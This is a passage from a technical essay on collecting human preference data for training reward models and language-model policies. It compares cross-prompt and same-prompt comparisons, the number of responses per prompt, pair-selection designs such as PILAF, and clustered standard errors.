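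Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, and the gold model scored the picks. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels generally picked better responses on both datasets, and the same pattern appeared with prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Learning the prompts' levels cannot directly explain this advantage, because each pick was made among responses to the same prompt.

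Two artificial conditions helped to show when cross-prompt labels are useful. In the first, the researchers kept only the two responses of the ten that the gold model ranked in the middle. Same-prompt labels on these similar responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. In the second, they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Cross-prompt labels then had a smaller advantage but did no obvious harm. Across all conditions, cross-prompt labels helped most where the average gap between same-prompt responses was smallest.

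Sun and colleagues also found that randomly drawn pairs had average reward gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and concluded that ordinary preference data probably lack variety in the same way. This may be too pessimistic. If rewards were normally distributed, the average gap would be about 0.25 standard deviations for the middle two of ten responses, 1.13 for a random pair and 3.08 for the two extremes. The gap for a random pair would be closer to the middle pair's than to that of the extremes, but still more than four times the middle pair's.

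These results date from 2024, and the closest replication comes from the same researchers. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using three language models, the same two datasets and, again, simulated labels. For every rule, cross-prompt comparisons improved learning in most cases. The original result therefore looks robust within the simulation, but the replication does not test the assumption that people judge cross-prompt pairs as the gold model does.

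### Accurate labels and informative labels

The theorem counts a label as correct if it identifies the response with the higher reward, whether the reward gap comes from the responses or the prompts. But a developer who wants to rank answers to one prompt needs to learn about the responses, and a large difference between prompts can make a label easy to get right even if it provides little information about the responses.

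In the earlier example, the effects of the easy and hard prompts differ by 2 points, and a response with a worked example (A) is 1 point better than one without (B). If these points are Bradley-Terry rewards, a same-prompt label has a gap of 1 and is correct 73% of the time. Across prompts, the gap is 3 when A answers the easy prompt and 1 when B does, so labels are correct 84% of the time on average. But a label's information about A's advantage is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This averages 0.197 for same-prompt labels and 0.121 for cross-prompt labels, so cross-prompt labels provide 39% less information despite being 11 percentage points more accurate. This assumes the difference between the prompts is known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same data, cross-prompt labels provide only 37% as much information about A's advantage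 as the same number of same-prompt labels.

Differences between prompts are usually smaller than this. The typical cross-prompt gap is 1/√(1 − ρ) times the typical same-prompt gap, where ρ is the between-prompt share. At HelpSteer's ρ of 0.26, it is only 16% larger, and the increase comes entirely from prompt effects. In the corrected example with β²σ² = 1, this would raise accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8% and lower the average of p(1 − p) from 0.182 to 0.169, so each label would give about 7% less information about a minor feature that varies equally in both designs.

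The theorem concerns true rewards, so a between-prompt share with annotator error removed is arguably fairer to use. For HelpSteer, that share was between 0.32 and 0.55, which would make cross-prompt gaps 21 to 49% larger than same-prompt gaps and raise accuracy to between 75% and 79%. These figures somewhat strengthen the case for cross-prompt labels, but the extra gap still comes from differences between prompts.

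Wider reward gaps add information when they come from the feature the developer wants to study, but only up to a gap of about 2.4, according to the earlier Fisher information calculation. Beyond that, labels keep getting more accurate, but each one contributes less information. Sun and colleagues also conclude from their error bound that developers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. Converting an error in predicted probability to an error in reward requires dividing by p(1 − p), which approaches zero for one-sided pairs, so the same probability error produces a larger reward error.

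A better argument for cross-prompt comparisons than label accuracy is that responses to different prompts differ more. If λ is the correlation between a feature's values in two responses to the same prompt, the average squared difference in that feature is 1/(1 − λ) times as large across prompts. For HelpSteer's verbosity ratings, where λ is 0.46, it is 85% larger. A reward model can use this extra variation to learn how verbosity affects reward, then apply what it learned when comparing responses to the same prompt.

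Shen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Of the eight rules, the one that gained most from cross-prompt comparisons selects pairs whose predicted result under the current reward model is close to 50:50. Under the theorem's assumption, labels are least accurate for pairs with nearly equal rewards, so higher label accuracy is unlikely to explain the improvement. It is more likely that a cross-prompt pool contains many pairs with similar rewards but very different texts, and this combination makes a comparison informative.

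The extra variation from cross-prompt comparisons can also mislead the reward model. These comparisons bring back prompt-level confounding, as in the code-block example, unless the model can separate the prompt's effect from the response's. The simulations may have been an easy case, because the gold model is a single function of the text and may reward the same features within and between prompts.

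### How people compare answers to different questions

The simulated annotator uses only the two responses' gold-model rewards, so it compares a recipe with a proof as accurately as two recipes with the same reward gap. A person must judge how well each response suits its own prompt and then put the two judgements on one scale. Any extra error in this step would reduce accuracy, and the theorem does not account for it. With ρ = 0.26, a 16% increase in the typical size of the annotator's error would cancel the benefit of the larger reward gap in cross-prompt comparisons. With the error-corrected shares, the increase would have to be between 21% and 49%.

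The gold model may also exaggerate how much prompts differ. When released reward models and automated judges scored HelpSteer, their between-prompt shares were 0.45 to 0.65, which implies cross-prompt gaps 35 to 69% larger than same-prompt gaps. This range overlaps with the error-corrected human range but extends well above it. Developers also usually train reward models on matched comparisons, which do not determine the overall score level for each prompt, and a simulated annotator uses those levels to compare responses across prompts.

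Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 human comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some pairs of responses shared an instruction. In the others, the instructions differed, and annotators judged which response better answered its own. Annotators could also call the two responses equal.

| Data | Human agreement, same prompt | Human agreement, different prompts |
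|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Helpful dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives an average of 68% for the cross-prompt comparisons, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. If the 2,000 comparisons were split evenly among the four conditions, each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points. The 7-point drop for summaries would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the 1.3-point drop for dialogue could easily be noise.

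People can evidently make these comparisons with reasonable consistency. Bansal and colleagues found cases where annotators clearly preferred one of two responses that had each lost the comparison on its own prompt, so the cross-prompt judgement added information that the original labels lacked. But the larger gaps between responses to different prompts should have made annotators agree more often, and agreement did not rise on either dataset. One possible reason is that annotators who are asked how well a response answers its own instruction may make allowances for a hard prompt, which removes part of the prompt effect that was supposed to widen the gap. Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, though, since annotators can make the same mistake.

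Bansal and colleagues also trained a language model on cross-prompt preferences using joint preference optimization. Its win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than that of direct preference optimization (DPO) on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of human cross-prompt labels, because ChatGPT supplied about 50,000 comparisons to the project, far more than people did. The method also changes the loss as well as the data, by including the probability of the instruction.

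### Reusing same-prompt labels across prompts

Developers can also create cross-prompt pairs from existing annotations. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes ordinary preference data, pairs the chosen response to one prompt with the rejected response to another, and treats the chosen response as the better one in training. The method gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar in meaning, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. It can also use datasets in which the chosen and rejected responses never shared a prompt.

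These constructed labels can be wrong because a chosen response has only been preferred to one alternative, a problem that direct cross-prompt judgements need not have. In the two-prompt example, the chosen answer to the hard prompt was rated 2 and the rejected answer to the easy prompt was rated 3, but the method would train the model to favour the answer rated 2. Weighting by similarity reduces this problem only if prompts with similar wording have similar prompt effects.

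The derivation also depends on this assumption, because DPO's normalizing term β log Z(x) does not cancel when the two responses answer different prompts. Yin and colleagues leave the term out, arguing that similar prompts should have similar values of Z.

In tests on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B, the method outperformed DPO and KTO on dialogue, summarization and AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following. A successor, *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), adapts the approach to image generators. These results suggest that contrasts between related prompts can help policy training. They provide little evidence about whether to spend an annotation budget on cross-prompt comparisons, because the method reuses existing labels.

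### Margin and connectivity

Whether extra variation between responses improves a reward model depends on which distinctions the model must make in use. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this using two quantities, margin and connectivity.

The margin is the true reward gap between two responses that the model must rank for the same prompt. The model ranks them correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so larger margins allow more error. Comparing responses across prompts during training does not change the margin, because the model must still rank the same responses later.

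Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons can expose a wrong reward model. Take two candidate reward functions, f and g, and let d = f − g be their disagreement about each response. Connectivity is the lowest value, over all pairs of candidates, of

(average squared difference in d between compared responses) / (average variance of d within test prompts)

A low value means that two candidates can rank test responses differently while agreeing on nearly every training comparison. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on ranking accuracy of the form

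share of test pairs with margin at least k − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k gives the best bound. Here complexity depends on how flexible the reward model is and falls as the dataset grows.

The theory covers same-prompt comparisons, but its definition of connectivity extends easily to cross-prompt ones. Suppose that training and test responses come from the same distribution. Let W be the average variance of d within prompts and B the variance of its prompt averages. Two random responses to the same prompt have an average squared difference in d of 2W, and dividing by W gives a ratio of 2. For two random responses to different prompts, the average squared difference is 2(W + B), and the ratio is 2(1 + B/W). Cross-prompt comparisons therefore never lower connectivity in this calculation. However, connectivity is the worst-case ratio, so they don't raise it if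 some possible disagreement shows up only within prompts, where B = 0.

This helps to explain the experiment with middle-ranked responses. The researchers chose pairs with nearly equal rewards, so a reward model that had learned the true reward would differ very little on those pairs from one that gave every response the same score. But the two models would rank 500 varied test responses very differently. Pairing the same responses across prompts adds the differences between prompts, which makes it easier to detect that the second model is wrong.

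Pukdee and colleagues tested the effects of margins and connectivity on synthetic problems with 16 items. Increasing the smallest margins without changing the order of the items improved accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons. Choosing losing responses that were extremely easy or hard to beat lowered both connectivity and accuracy. Increasing connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

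They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference datasets. Each reward model was a linear layer on fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested every model on the same set of UltraFeedback pairs, which a separate reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
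| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes, had the smallest margin but beat both datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with less connectivity than SHP but a larger margin. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that both quantities matter. Four datasets are too few to establish that, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt. The first two rows also fit poorly, because HH-RLHF had slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite a larger margin and almost four times the connectivity.

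All four datasets consist of same-prompt comparisons, so the experiment does not test cross-prompt data. But it suggests that a developer whose comparisons are poorly connected should first check whether the training prompts resemble the prompts the reward model will be used on. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF did poorly because they focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Comparing responses across safety prompts would not add the general instructions those two datasets lack.

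### Conditions that favour each design

Matched comparisons are better when the reward model will rank answers to the same prompt and the developer can obtain answers that differ in useful ways. Choosing varied answers within each prompt removes much of the advantage that cross-prompt labels had in the simulations, and annotators need to read only one prompt per comparison. The case for matching is strongest in datasets that mix very different tasks, because people may find cross-prompt comparisons hard to make there and features such as code blocks or length are most likely to be tied to the prompt.

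Cross-prompt comparisons are worth considering when the responses to each prompt remain nearly identical even after repeated sampling, or when only one response per prompt exists. Bansal and colleagues describe being able to use single responses as an advantage for languages with little data. The prompts should be similar enough for people to judge the responses on one scale. Shen and colleagues give the example of two prompts that differ by a word but mean the same thing. They acknowledge that for other prompts the reward might change too abruptly for what is learned from one to help with another.

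A reward model used to filter a mixed pool also needs data that link the levels of different prompts. The developer can keep most comparisons matched and add some cross-prompt ones. If every prompt had its own unrelated level, linking 1,000 prompts would take at least 999 cross-prompt comparisons. A reward model that predicts levels from the text may need fewer.

A pilot can check the most important assumption, that annotators judge cross-prompt pairs about as reliably as same-prompt pairs. Two people would independently label each pair in both designs. With agreement near 70%, detecting a 5-point difference in agreement with 80% power would take roughly 1,300 pairs of each kind. Annotators might still agree on some cross-prompt pairs only because one prompt is easier to answer well, so the developer should also train a small reward model on each set and compare how well the two models rank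 new answers to the same prompt.

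## Dividing a labelling budget among prompts, responses and pairs

A developer who uses matched comparisons must still decide how many prompts to use, how many responses to collect for each, and which responses annotators should compare. More responses to the same prompt average out the noise within that prompt, but they cannot make up for prompts left out of the sample. The right balance depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

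### Responses per prompt for an average rating

Suppose the developer wants to know a language model's average rating on some class of prompts. They use P prompts and have annotators rate n responses to each. A prompt costs c_x to obtain and read, and each rated response costs a further c_y. With rating variance σ² and between-prompt share ρ, the average rating has variance

(σ²/P) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

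A budget B pays for P = B/(c_x + n c_y) prompts. Substituting for P, the variance is σ²/B times

(c_x + n c_y)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = c_x ρ + c_y(1 − ρ) + n c_y ρ + c_x(1 − ρ)/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √((c_x/c_y)(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a prompt costs four times as much as a rated response and ρ is 0.26, as in HelpSteer, the best number of responses per prompt, n, is about 3.4. Rounding to 3 or 4 raises the cost of a given precision by less than 1%. Using two responses per prompt would cost 7% more than the optimum, eight 20% more, and one 41% more.

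The answer is more sensitive to the inputs than to rounding. At the same cost ratio, the best n is 6 when ρ is 0.10 and 1.5 when ρ is 0.65. If prompts are free from chat logs and reading one costs only as much as rating a response, the best n at ρ = 0.26 falls to 1.7. When ρ is near zero, as in HelpSteer2, the formula gives a very large number of responses to very few prompts. That allocation would be unwise because a small error in ρ would then matter a great deal.

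### Responses per prompt for a difference

Now suppose the developer wants to know how much better answers with a worked example (A) are than answers without one (B). The prompt effect a(x) cancels, so the optimum depends on how much A's advantage varies from prompt to prompt, not on ρ. A worked example might help a lot with a statistics question and not at all with a request for a poem.

Let V_δ be the variance of A's advantage across prompts, and let σ_w² = σ²(1 − ρ) be the variance among responses of one kind to one prompt. With n/2 responses of each kind per prompt, the estimated average advantage has variance

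(1/P)(V_δ + 4σ_w²/n)

The same minimization gives

n = 2√((c_x/c_y) σ_w²/V_δ)

In HelpSteer, σ_w² is about 0.63 squared points. If A's advantage had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across prompts, the best n at a cost ratio of 4 would be 6.3, or about three responses of each kind per prompt. Getting the same precision with one response of each kind per prompt would cost 35% more. If A's advantage were identical on every prompt, the cheapest design would be a single prompt with very many responses.

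The optimal number of responses per prompt for estimating the difference is 2√(Var(a)/V_δ) times the optimal number for estimating the average, so the two are equal only when V_δ is four times Var(a). In HelpSteer, that would require A's advantage to have a standard deviation of about 0.94 points, which is more than most features of style seem likely to produce. A developer who wants to measure a difference should therefore usually collect more responses per prompt than one who wants an average.

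A reward model has to learn many effects and how each depends on the prompt, which neither formula quite describes. This favours more prompts, though it is hard to say how many more. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) offers some evidence on the related problem of building a test set. In its simulations with a fixed number of comparisons, using more responses per prompt made a reward model's test accuracy a better guide to its performance in best-of-N selection. The benefit faded quickly as responses were added, and was not significant for policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

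### What a ranking is worth

An annotator who ranks K responses to one prompt implicitly makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 36 for nine responses. These comparisons overlap heavily, because nine responses have only eight independent reward gaps, and an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Misjudging one response also affects all eight comparisons that include it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in the same training batch, which also let the network process each response only once.

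*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares splitting each ranking into pairs with using the ranking as a whole. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, the annotator picks a response as best with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, both methods converge on the true reward, but the full-ranking method has smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, its advantage was larger with nine responses per ranking than with four.

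Under their formulas, when the rewards are nearly equal and the responses are random draws, a choice among m responses provides information V(1 − 1/m) about the effect of a feature z with variance V. A full ranking of K responses combines choices among K, K − 1, and so on down to 2 responses, so it provides V(K − H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A single comparison provides V/2, so a full ranking provides as much information as 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons. If the developer splits the ranking into pairs, their errors are correlated, and the variance of the estimate is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be with independent pairs.

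| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons, full ranking | Worth when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting each ranking into pairs loses 6% of the information with four responses and 12% with nine. This loss is modest given that splitting allows the use of ordinary reward model code. The full-ranking method keeps its advantage only if people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

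Although the comparisons in a ranking overlap, nine ranked responses provide about 1.4 comparisons' worth of information per response read, whereas separate pairs provide 0.5. But this calculation assumes that annotators rank nine responses as carefully as two, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options. A developer could make the annotators' errors independent by having a different annotator judge each pair, but comparisons involving the same response would still share any of its peculiarities that the reward model's features don't capture.

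Some projects spend their labelling budget on individual responses instead. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a language model scores each response separately on four qualities, and the response with the higher average is preferred. Every pair of scored responses can then be compared without further labelling, and the pairs overlap in the same way.

### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

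Generating a response usually costs far less than a human judgement, so a developer can generate many responses and pay annotators to compare only the most useful pairs. Han and colleagues worked out which pairs to choose for DPO when the developer must select them all before seeing any labels.

Their theory describes each pair by a vector g, the rate at which the reward gap implied by the DPO policy changes with each of the policy's parameters. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a vector of features φ, up to a normalizing term, then g = β[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)], where β is the strength of the DPO penalty. A design D gives every available pair a probability of selection. Its information matrix is the average

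Σ_D = E_D[g gᵀ]

A second matrix, I, is the Fisher information of the best policy. In the linear case it is the covariance of the features among the responses that this policy would give to one prompt, averaged over prompts. It measures which errors matter, because a wrong weight on a feature does no harm if the policy's responses never vary in that feature. The design criterion combines the two matrices:

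minimize tr(I Σ_D⁻¹)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the inverse covers only the directions that matched comparisons can identify.

Han and colleagues justify the criterion with bounds on the optimality gap, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best trade between reward and drift. Given n labels, with n large enough, the gap for DPO is with high probability at most

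(C₁/n) tr(I Σ_D⁻¹)

They also prove that, for any method of estimating the policy from the same comparisons, the average gap is at least C₂/n times the average of the same trace, with both averages taken over a prior on the true parameters. The proof first shows that the gap is roughly a squared parameter error weighted by I. The parameter error has a covariance of roughly Σ_D⁻¹/n, and weighting this by I gives the trace divided by n.

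Suppose two features matter, and each available pair differs by one unit in exactly one of them. The best policy's responses have variance 9 in the first feature and 1 in the second. If a share w of the labels goes to pairs that differ in the first feature, the trace is proportional to 9/w + 1/(1 − w). This is 20 for an even split and reaches its minimum of 16 at w = 3/4. The even split therefore needs 25% more labels to reach the same bound. Putting every label on the first feature would leave the second unknown and make the bound infinite.

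The bounds match only up to the constants C₁ and C₂, which may be far apart. They are therefore a reason to avoid designs with a much larger trace, but they don't guarantee that a design with a 10% smaller trace will train a better policy. The choice of criterion also depends on the goal. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about evaluating models, minimizes the unweighted trace of the covariance matrix to get short confidence intervals for each quantity.

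In practice, I and Σ_D cannot be computed exactly because they depend on the best policy, which is not yet known. Han and colleagues substitute the reference model for it and prove that the resulting trace is within a constant factor of the minimum, where the factor depends on how far the best policy is from the reference model. In their synthetic tests, this plug-in design did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. Choosing pairs uniformly did worse, and favouring responses with high probability under the reference model did poorly.

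### The IMDb and Anthropic-HH experiments

The IMDb experiments used GPT-2-large fine-tuned on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Each experiment compared the design with a simple baseline at 175 labelled pairs.

| Task | Candidates | Baseline | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | 1,000 prompts, 2 responses each | First 175 prompts | 30 |
| Choosing responses | 175 prompts, 8 responses each | First 2 responses to each prompt | 80 |

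Han and colleagues used the model's internal representation of each response as φ to compute the weights. They trained DPO policies at seven penalty strengths from 0.05 to 5, and the designed datasets gave a better trade-off between reward and drift in both tasks. However, choosing among eight responses per prompt meant generating 1,400 responses instead of 350, which is worthwhile only where labels are expensive.

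A larger test used Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. A separate policy was trained on each selection of 80,400 or 96,480 pairs (50% or 60%), and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with the dataset's preferred responses on 500 test prompts. The policy trained on the designed selection had the higher win rate at both sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

I would put more weight on the IMDb result than on the HH-RLHF result. HH-RLHF supplies one ready-made pair per prompt, so the experiment tests which prompts to keep, but not which responses to compare. The baseline took the first pairs in the pool rather than a random sample, so it would have covered fewer kinds of prompt if the pool was sorted by source. The reference model had already been trained on the preferred response from every pair, including the pairs that the experiment treated as unlabelled. A win rate from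 500 prompts also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences at a single temperature are weak evidence.

### PILAF and the value of a close call

The matrix Σ_D leaves out p(1 − p), the factor that makes a Bradley-Terry label less informative when almost everyone would choose the same response. Han and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which lets them absorb this factor into the constants. Their criterion can therefore score a pair with a nearly certain label as highly as a pair that divides labellers almost evenly.

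Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, keep the factor. By their formula the most informative pairs have similar rewards but very different effects on the model's parameters. PILAF does not pick pairs from a pool, though. It changes how the policy generates them, in three steps:

1. For half of the prompts, draw both responses from the current policy, as usual.
2. For the other half, draw one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and one from a version pulled back towards it.
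3. Collect a label for each pair and train with DPO.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and then converts these scores to probabilities. If h and h_ref are the logits of the current policy and the reference model, the pushed version uses (1 + β)h − βh_ref and the pulled version uses (1 − β)h + βh_ref. The experiments use β = 0.1, which keeps both versions close to the current policy.

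Mixing the two kinds of pair compensates for the less informative labels on pairs with a wide reward gap. Let Δ be the reward gap that the current policy implies. In the exact version of the rule, which also weights prompts, a pair appears 1 + cosh Δ times as often as under ordinary sampling, up to a constant. If the implied gap is right, the Bradley-Terry factor p(1 − p), which measures how informative a label is, equals 1/(2(1 + cosh Δ)). The product of the two is constant, so the more frequent sampling exactly offsets the loss of information per label, and the information matrix is proportional to I.

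Feng and colleagues call this optimal because, to a first approximation, it points the DPO gradient in the direction that most improves the true objective. It does not minimize the trace criterion. In the two-feature example, matching I puts 90% of the labels on the first feature and gives a trace of 20, the same as an even split.

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF prompts, and a reward model supplied the labels. The objective in this table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reference model. "Iterative" training collects labels in rounds, and "online" training collects them at every step.

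| How the pair is drawn | Reward, iterative | Drift, iterative | Objective, iterative | Objective, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In iterative training, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through, and Feng and colleagues estimate that it saved over 40% of labels and computation. PILAF takes about three model passes on average to generate a pair, compared with two for ordinary sampling and eight for the best-and-worst method.

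The simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the same reward model scores the finished policies. The results therefore show that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it works with human annotators. PILAF also doesn't help with a first batch of labels, because all the versions of the policy are identical until training has moved it away from the reference model.

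### Pairing high-scored with low-scored responses

A common shortcut is to score many responses with an existing reward model and train on the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this shortcut by sampling 200 responses per prompt and marking seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate DPO policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

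These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | 43.1% |
| Maximum | 2 SD below the mean | 48.1% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below the mean | 48.2% |
| Maximum | 1 SD below the mean | 47.8% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 1 SD above the mean | 34.6% |

The lowest-scored of 200 responses was a poor choice for the rejected response in a pair. Policies trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. They recommend using the lowest-scored of five random responses as the rejected one, however many the developer samples to find a good one. If scores are normally distributed, that response lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the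 mean.

Two high-scoring responses may be alike in most respects, which would violate the other half of Feng and colleagues' condition, and two close scores may be in the wrong order. Either problem could explain the last row without contradicting PILAF's preference for closely matched pairs. A reward model scored all 200 responses here, so the experiment concerns how to use existing scores and provides little evidence about which pairs to send to people.

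Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps between responses, and trained again. For Llama-2-7B, the policy trained with the best filtered set (60% of the pairs) had a win rate of 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for the full set and 80.5% for the best random subset. The other two models they tested also improved.

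If labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, discarding close pairs could only lose information. One explanation is that the labels on close pairs were less reliable than the model predicts. When GPT-4 relabelled 512 pairs, it agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. Another possibility is that filtering mostly changed the scale of the reward. The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others but gave wider gaps, and a larger reward scale has the same effect as a weaker penalty on drift. In either case, the method saves no labels, because every pair must be labelled before any are discarded.

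*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposes generating many responses and labelling a small subset chosen for both diversity and quality, which at least avoids near-duplicate pairs. *AIR* (2025) found that DPO did better on prompts whose responses varied less in score, which suggests that the prompts with the widest score gaps are not always the best ones to label.

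### A worked allocation

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 units, and each prompt costs 4 units and each rated response costs 1. The developer wants to estimate both the average rating and the advantage of answers with a worked example (A) over answers without one (B), and uses equal numbers of each. The variances come from HelpSteer, and we assume that A's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across prompts.

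| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average | Standard error of A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,667 | 0.0179 | 0.0301 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.0174 | 0.0265 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.0180 | 0.0259 |
| 8 | 833 | 0.0189 | 0.0260 |

Four responses per prompt is the sensible choice because it is the best of these designs for the average and nearly the best for the advantage.

The 0.5 is a guess, which the developer can replace with an estimate from a pilot. To estimate V_δ, the developer calculates the A-minus-B difference for each prompt, takes the variance of those differences, and subtracts the part due to noise within prompts. With 100 prompts and four responses each, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the true value is 0.25. This rough estimate is still useful because the costs change little near the optimum.

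To train a reward model, the developer might generate eight responses per prompt and use Han and colleagues' weights to decide which pairs to show annotators. I would still choose perhaps a fifth of the pairs at random, because the weights depend on a representation that may miss something people care about, and because random pairs make a fairer test set. If annotators can judge single responses much more cheaply than pairs, using unpaired ratings may change how the budget should be divided.

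### Standard errors clustered by prompt

The 5,000 ratings in this allocation are not independent, because they come from only 1,250 prompts. Treating them as independent understates the variance of the average rating by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, or 1.78, which gives a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.017. An easy correction is to average the ratings for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 1,250 averages. The same method works for A's advantage, using one difference per prompt.

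Comparisons need a little more work. Let p be the fitted probability that the first response in a pair wins, y the label (1 if it did win, 0 otherwise) and Δz the difference in the feature. For each prompt, add up the terms for all its pairs:

G_x = Σ (y − p)Δz

The clustered variance of the estimated effect is then

Σ_x G_x² / [Σ p(1 − p)(Δz)²]²

where the sum in the denominator covers every pair in the dataset. The important step is to add within each prompt before squaring. Squaring each pair's term separately would treat the pairs as independent. The large-sample variance that Zhu and colleagues derive for split rankings has this clustered form, with matrices in place of single numbers.

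Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, two from A and two from B, and A's true advantage is close to zero. Each ranking gives four comparisons of A with B, so 1,250 prompts give 5,000 comparisons. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.028 on the log-odds scale. Clustering by prompt raises it to 0.037, consistent with multiplying the variance by (K + 1)/3 for K = 4 responses. If A's advantage also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct standard error is about 0.039, and the same clustered formula accounts for this variation.

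The method relies on many independent prompts. Fifty variations on one template should count as a single cluster. When one annotator labels hundreds of prompts, those labels are also dependent, so the analysis should cluster by annotator as well.

The developer can estimate the uncertainty in a large neural reward model, which no simple formula gives, by resampling whole prompts with replacement, retraining on each resampled dataset, and measuring how much the results vary. If retraining takes too much compute, they can at least calculate test accuracy for each prompt and take the standard error across prompts. All the comparisons from one prompt should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model is tested on responses it has already seen.

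## Deciding when cheaper unpaired ratings are worth using

Matched comparisons usually require paid annotators, while many chatbot users rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue for training on such ratings because products can collect far more of them. They add that comparisons may become more expensive as models improve, because two strong answers are hard to tell apart. But the prompt effect a(x), which cancels in a matched comparison, remains in an unpaired rating. Each rating is therefore usually worth less than half a pair, and some of its error may be bias, which more ratings cannot remove.

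### The break-even price

Consider again the advantage of answers with a worked example (A) over answers without one (B). P rated pairs estimate it with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/P, and N unpaired ratings, half of each kind and each on its own prompt, with variance 4σ²/N. If a rated pair costs c_p and an unpaired rating costs c_u, a budget M buys M/c_p pairs or M/c_u ratings, and the variances are

matched: 2σ²(1 − ρ)c_p/M

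unpaired: 4σ²c_u/M

The unpaired design has the smaller variance when

c_u/c_p < (1 − ρ)/2

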